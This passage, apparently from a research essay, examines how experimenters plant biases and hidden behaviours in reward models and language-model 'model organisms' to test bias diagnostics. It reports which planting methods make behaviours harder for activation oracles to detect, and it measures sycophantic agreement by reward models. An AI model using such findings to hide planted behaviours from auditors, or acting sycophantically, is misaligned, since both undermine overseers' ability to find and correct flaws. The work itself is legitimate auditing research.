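|---|---|---|
| Simplicity of the feature | A phrase, header or list that a text pattern can detect | Anything from bold type to plausible false details |
| Presence rate | The experimenter's choice, sometimes half of all responses | 0 to 33 per cent for 17 candidates in one reward model |
| Size of effect | Adjustable, and known or measurable | Varies between reward models, sometimes in sign |
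| Dependence on the prompt | Usually none intended | Lists rewarded on how-to questions but not on a broad mix |
| Entanglement with quality | Usually none intended | Agreeing with the user is right when the user is right |
| Number present at once | One or two, on top of the model's natural biases | At least five kinds in each of five reward models |

### Rare features and particular prompts

Wang and colleagues measured how often each of their 17 candidate biases occurred in the sampled responses before any rewriting. The rates ranged from 0 to 33.1 per cent, with a median of 5.5. Five of them, including triple spaces and the closing phrase "Hope this helps!", had a rate of 0.0. By contrast, the planting experiment put its marker, "Sure, here is the response:", in half of all responses. Automated discovery works best at intermediate rates, so a marker that common is easy to find.

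Wang and colleagues' search method may explain some of the low rates. It tests a feature by adding it to responses, so if 90 per cent of responses already have the feature, the search can measure at most about a tenth of its effect. It could therefore have missed biases towards very common features. The responses also came from six open models, and a policy trained to raise this reward might write quite differently.

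The same team tested seven formatting features on two sets of prompts. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of data sets, Skywork-V2-8B favoured only bold type. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. A broad average can hide a preference like this. Suppose how-to questions make up 5 per cent of the broad mix, and a list adds 1.0 points on those and nothing on the rest, so the average effect is 0.05 points. If the change in score has a standard deviation of 1 from prompt to prompt, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would detect the bias only about 30 per cent of the time with 512 broad prompts, but almost always with 64 how-to prompts. A planted bonus that applies to every prompt can't test whether an investigator looks at the right kind of prompt.

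Natural biases also occur together in the same model. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models had biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty, the position of an answer in a list, agreement with the user, and the writing style of particular language models. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average. Position effects ranged from 2 to 28 per cent.

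A test with a single planted bias can't show whether a diagnostic would have found the natural biases in the same reward model.

### From a skew in the labels to a preference in the model

Both kinds of bias can begin with a modest imbalance in the preference labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* looks for such imbalances in five features: length, structure (meaning lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It counts them in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference collection, the training data for all four reward models in the study. When only one response was structured, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time.

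If the two responses differed in no other way, Bradley–Terry training on these labels would give structure a bonus of $\log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64$ and jargon a bonus of 0.18. An experimenter could produce the same skews in pairs of equal quality by setting 31 per cent of the labels to favour structure, or 9 per cent to favour jargon. The real pairs also differed in quality, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of a realistic planted bias.

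To find out what the reward models had learned, the team used RATE's double rewriting to make 100 pairs of responses per feature, with one response in each pair having more of the feature. Three people judged each pair. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between feature and preference was −0.12 for the human majority and +0.36 for the reward models. The study describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but the opposite signs matter more than the ratio, because the models favoured these features on average while people slightly disfavoured them.

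The evidence that training turned a weak skew into a strong preference is mixed, because the −0.12 comes from new judgements on edited pairs, not from the training labels. The training labels were more favourable to jargon than the new judges were, so the models may have learned part of this preference directly from their data.

Comparing annotators' choices on natural pairs with models' choices on edited pairs can mislead, as the results for structure show. Annotators chose the structured response in 65.5 per cent of the natural pairs, and the models preferred it in 89.5 per cent of the edited ones. But human judges favoured structure on the edited pairs about as often as the models did. In a natural pair, a difference in accuracy or tone can outweigh a preference for lists. When an edit removes these differences, the same preference decides many more pairs. A reward model that always added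 0.64 for structure would choose the structured response in every perfectly edited pair.

Jargon and vagueness are clearer cases of harmful bias. For each, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the edited pairs.

The team also tried to remove the biases by using GPT-4o to add one feature at a time to rejected responses, then training the reward models further on the new pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. People had wanted much of the structure that the models rewarded, so training the models against it made them less accurate. Removing a planted preference for a meaningless marker does no such harm, so a test that uses such a marker can't show whether a diagnostic would lead developers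 to remove something useful.

### Biases that a single direction can remove

Fein and colleagues divide reward model biases into two classes according to how well a simple correction works. They collect the reward model's final-layer activations for responses with a feature and for responses without it, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to unit length. This gives a direction $p$. They then remove that direction from the activations $h$ of every response:

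$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 in most of their experiments. If the score is a weighted sum of the final activations, $r = w^{\top}h + c$, the correction changes it by $-\alpha\,(p^{\top}h)(w^{\top}p)$. It can therefore cancel a bias that acts as an extra amount added to the score in proportion to one internal quantity.

The correction reduced the biases for length and uncertainty and, in some models, the bias for position. Fein and colleagues call these biases low-complexity. On a general benchmark, the correlation between length and reward in the older DeBERTa model fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across all five models fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

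Sycophancy and sensitivity to a particular model's style resisted the correction, so Fein and colleagues call them high-complexity. To measure sycophancy, they took only questions that the reward model answered correctly without help, added a suggested answer from the user, and measured how often the reward model agreed with it. An ideal model would never agree with a wrong suggestion and always agree with a right one.

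| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion (%) | Agrees with a right suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |

The last column shows that this is more than a bonus for agreement. Every model had already ranked the correct answer first, so a fixed bonus for agreeing with a correct user would have left all the rates at 100 per cent. But when the user suggested the correct answer, Skywork-Llama-8B stopped ranking it first about one time in ten, so the suggestion must also have changed the scores in some other way. Planting "sycophancy" as a constant bonus would not reproduce this behaviour.

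Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems. They think high-complexity biases are hard to correct because the features involved correlate with quality and with each other in the preference data.

Style sensitivity is even harder to describe, because there is no word or format that an investigator could name as the feature. The team measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of a given language model's writing, compared with the writing of nine other models. The correlation between this typicality and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

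Simple planting mostly imitates low-complexity biases. A constant bonus for an opening phrase is unrelated to quality, and a network could represent it along a single direction. But biases are classified by how they respond to one kind of correction, so a bias that looks simple may not belong to the low-complexity class. Fein and colleagues note that some reward models encode the same bias along several directions, and that the result of the correction also depends on the examples used to find the direction. An experimenter could check a planted bias by finding its direction from marked and unmarked copies of the same responses, removing that direction, and measuring the marker's effect again. Any remaining effect would mean that the bias is more complex than it appeared.

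### The same behaviour planted in different ways

A model organism is a language model with a deliberately planted behaviour. Experiments on model organisms give the best evidence that the planting method can change a test's result. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three odd behaviours in two language models of about a billion parameters each. The models learned false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts.

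The team used seven training methods. Three train a finished model further on example conversations, on documents that convey the behaviour indirectly, or on preference pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. Another three are the same methods with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, integrated DPO, repeats the model's whole original preference training stage with a small part of the data changed, and is meant to approximate what would have happened if the original data had contained the behaviour.

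For each behaviour, Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that all the methods produced it about equally often on 435 relevant prompts. Among the OLMo models with a preference for Italian food, for example, the rates were 9.2 to 14.5 per cent, compared with 3.0 per cent before planting. The researchers then tried to identify the behaviour from activations on unrelated prompts, using an activation oracle, which is a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activations.

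The oracle's success varied widely between training methods. An investigator using it identified the behaviour 41.1 per cent of the time on average, but only 10.8 per cent in models made with integrated DPO. The ranking of the other methods changed from one behaviour to the next. Reordering the training data made little difference in the one family where the team tried it, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the gaps between methods.

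Another 96 models learned the behaviour from responses written by a teacher model that had either learned it in training or been instructed to show it. When the teacher had learned the behaviour in training, the oracle identified it in the student models only 16.3 per cent of the time, and only 5.6 per cent of the time when the teacher had been trained with DPO. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that the original training data was stylistically unnatural and left a recognisable trace, while the students were trained only on their teacher's ordinary writing.

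Such signatures had already worried researchers. Earlier work had found that training a finished model on a narrow data set changes its activations even on unrelated text, and that amplifying the average change was often enough to make the model reveal what it had learned. Mixing in unrelated data seemed to reduce the problem, even at a tenth of the amount of the planted data. Szablewski and colleagues mixed in as much unrelated data as planted data and got inconsistent results. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four.

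*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that planting a bias can also damage a model, leaving it less coherent and less capable than one people would deploy. *How to train your model organism* measures this damage in 80 released models with a hidden decision rule. Their conversational quality was 85.7 per cent of the original model's, and a language model could often tell their reasoning from the original's.

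The study found that, among 19 models from the lottery experiment, the less damaged ones were easier to catch. A simple readout of the activations as words showed the behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. In the study's own medical models, the relationship depended on the bias. Race bias was easier to detect in models with better medical accuracy, while gender bias was harder to detect in models with better conversational quality. These are correlations, so they don't establish that the damage caused the difference.

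### What carries over to reward models

All of these experiments used language models, and most of the tools read internal activations. But counterfactual rewriting, regression and automated discovery use only a reward model's scores, so they would produce the same results for any two reward models that scored every text identically, however those models were trained. Hidden traces can only affect diagnostics that read activations or gradients, such as influence functions.

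Many planting experiments on reward models already resemble integrated DPO. Experimenters relabel a few per cent of a full preference set and then train on all of it, which mixes the planted signal with thousands of ordinary comparisons. The worry about narrow training applies more when an experimenter takes a finished reward model and trains it further on marker pairs alone.

However, the lottery experiment suggests that biases of equal average size may not be equally hard to find. Two reward models might both add 1.0 points for an opening "Sure" on the test prompts, while only one also rewards "Certainly". Similarly, the submarine models trained on documents mentioned submarines about as often as the others on military prompts, but an investigator who saw only their ordinary output had moderate success in identifying the habit. Szablewski and colleagues therefore left the OLMo versions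 out of their main comparison. On general prompts, those two OLMo models brought up submarines in 1 to 2 per cent of responses, against at most 0.4 per cent for the other OLMo submarine models.

The oracle and the word readout also generally worked much better when they could compare the changed model with the original. A planted reward model can have a matched control, but the owner of an ordinary reward model has no equivalent. A diagnostic that compares the two models has therefore passed an easier test than it would face in practice.

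### Are planted biases really the easy case?

The argument against planted tests is that they overstate how well diagnostics work. The planted marker is usually conspicuous, has the same effect everywhere and is unrelated to quality. A rewriting model can add it without changing much else, a regression can include it as a yes-or-no feature, and a language model may guess it from reading about reward model biases. A high recovery rate on such markers is therefore weak evidence that a diagnostic would detect a bias towards vague answers or invented quotations. The lottery results support this view, since the most realistic training method produced models that were among the hardest to interpret.

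An easy test can still be useful for ruling methods out. A diagnostic that can't find a large bonus for section headers when half of the responses have headers is unlikely to find a preference for false details that appears only on questions about made-up events. Wang and colleagues use their own planted test to claim only that their pipeline has probably not missed any obvious and pervasive biases. Even this claim goes somewhat further than the test can support, because it covered only the pipeline's first step.

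The two positions are compatible if planted biases are easier to find. This is usually plausible but isn't guaranteed, and it depends on the diagnostic. A method that reads the network's activations cannot find a bonus added to the score from outside the network, though it might detect a learned bias. An arbitrary marker is harder to guess than length or flattery, which any broadly trained language model would suggest. Training damage can also hide a planted behaviour, judging by the word readouts. In these cases, a method could fail the planted test and still find some natural biases.

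I think the first position is stronger for rewriting and regression, because their main difficulty is that bias is entangled with quality, and simple planting removes that entanglement. For automated discovery, the presence rate and the choice of prompts matter at least as much as entanglement, and an experimenter can make both realistic fairly easily.

### Designs that narrow the gap

The simplest way to make planted biases more like unplanned ones is to make them weaker. The skews in the Skywork data suggest bonuses of about 0.2 to 0.6 in log-odds, which is less than many planting recipes aim for. Weaker biases take more counterfactual pairs to detect. If the change in score from adding the marker has a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs about 15 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a mean change of 0.64, and about 200 pairs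 for a mean change of 0.18.

To make a bonus depend on the prompt, the experimenter can define

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + b\,t(x)\,m(y)$$

where $t(x)$ is 1 for, say, how-to questions and 0 for all others. The diagnostic should then report both the marker and the kind of prompt on which it matters. If the experimenter trains the bias in, the data should include marked responses to other prompts whose labels don't favour the marker, or the model may learn to reward it everywhere. *How to train your model organism* did something similar for its medical biases. For each one, it used 1,500 examples with the patient characteristic that was meant to trigger the bias and 500 without it, and found that the second group helped the model learn the condition. Separate measurements of the true effect on the two kinds of prompt would show whether this had worked in a reward model.

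Several planted biases can share one reward model. With three markers, an experimenter could train eight models, one for each combination, so that each marker is present in four models and absent in four. These models would show whether a diagnostic that detects a preference for lists on its own still detects it when the model also rewards headers. The experimenter has to measure every effect in every model, because one planted preference can weaken another, as happened when bold type dominated lists.

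Planting a bias that is entangled with quality takes more thought. An experimenter could plant a preference for agreement by changing labels only where the user is wrong. Agreement would still be a good sign on other prompts, so a diagnostic that just reported "favours agreement" would be only partly right. Min and colleagues' sycophancy flips are a step in this direction, since they favoured flattery and agreement in real responses instead of inserting a phrase. To imitate a style bias, an experimenter could take pairs in which only one response came from a particular language model and relabel some of them to favour that model's response. The experimenter would know the source of the bias but have no short description of it, which is much closer to the situation with Fein and colleagues' style biases.

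Full-scale training data makes the planted signal less conspicuous, but any extra data can also introduce unintended habits. In *How to train your model organism*, adding general conversations made the medical models' reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. With one source of conversations, 11.1 per cent of the reasoning used bulleted lists, compared with 1.5 per cent for the original model. An experimenter who dilutes planted pairs with new data should therefore train the control model on the same new data. Otherwise, a diagnostic may correctly report a preference for lists that came from the added data rather than the planted pairs.

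Second-hand learning could work for reward models too. The experimenter would plant a bias in one reward model, use that model to choose the winner in a large set of ordinary response pairs, and train a second model with a different base on those choices. The second model's training data would contain no artificially edited responses, so the marker would appear only where it occurred naturally, along with the differences in length, tone and accuracy that usually accompany it. The bias might become weaker or broader in the second model, so the experimenter would need to measure its true effect again there.

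Averaging a planted model's weights with those of the original is a way to limit damage with less compute. *How to train your model organism* reports that one medical model kept its full age bias when the original made up 20 per cent of the average, but that the bias fell below the required strength at 40 per cent or more. For a reward model, the natural choice for averaging would be the control model, which has the same starting point and can already score responses.

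An experimenter could also start with a natural bias and remove it. In the Skywork pairs where only one response was structured, the structured response won 65.5 per cent of the time. Reversing about 24 per cent of those wins would lower the rate to 50 per cent. The experimenter could then train one reward model on the original labels and another on the balanced ones, and test whether a diagnostic finds the difference. The texts and the original skew would both be real. But some of the structured responses' wins were deserved, so the balanced labels would also contain less information about quality, and the diagnostic might correctly detect that too.
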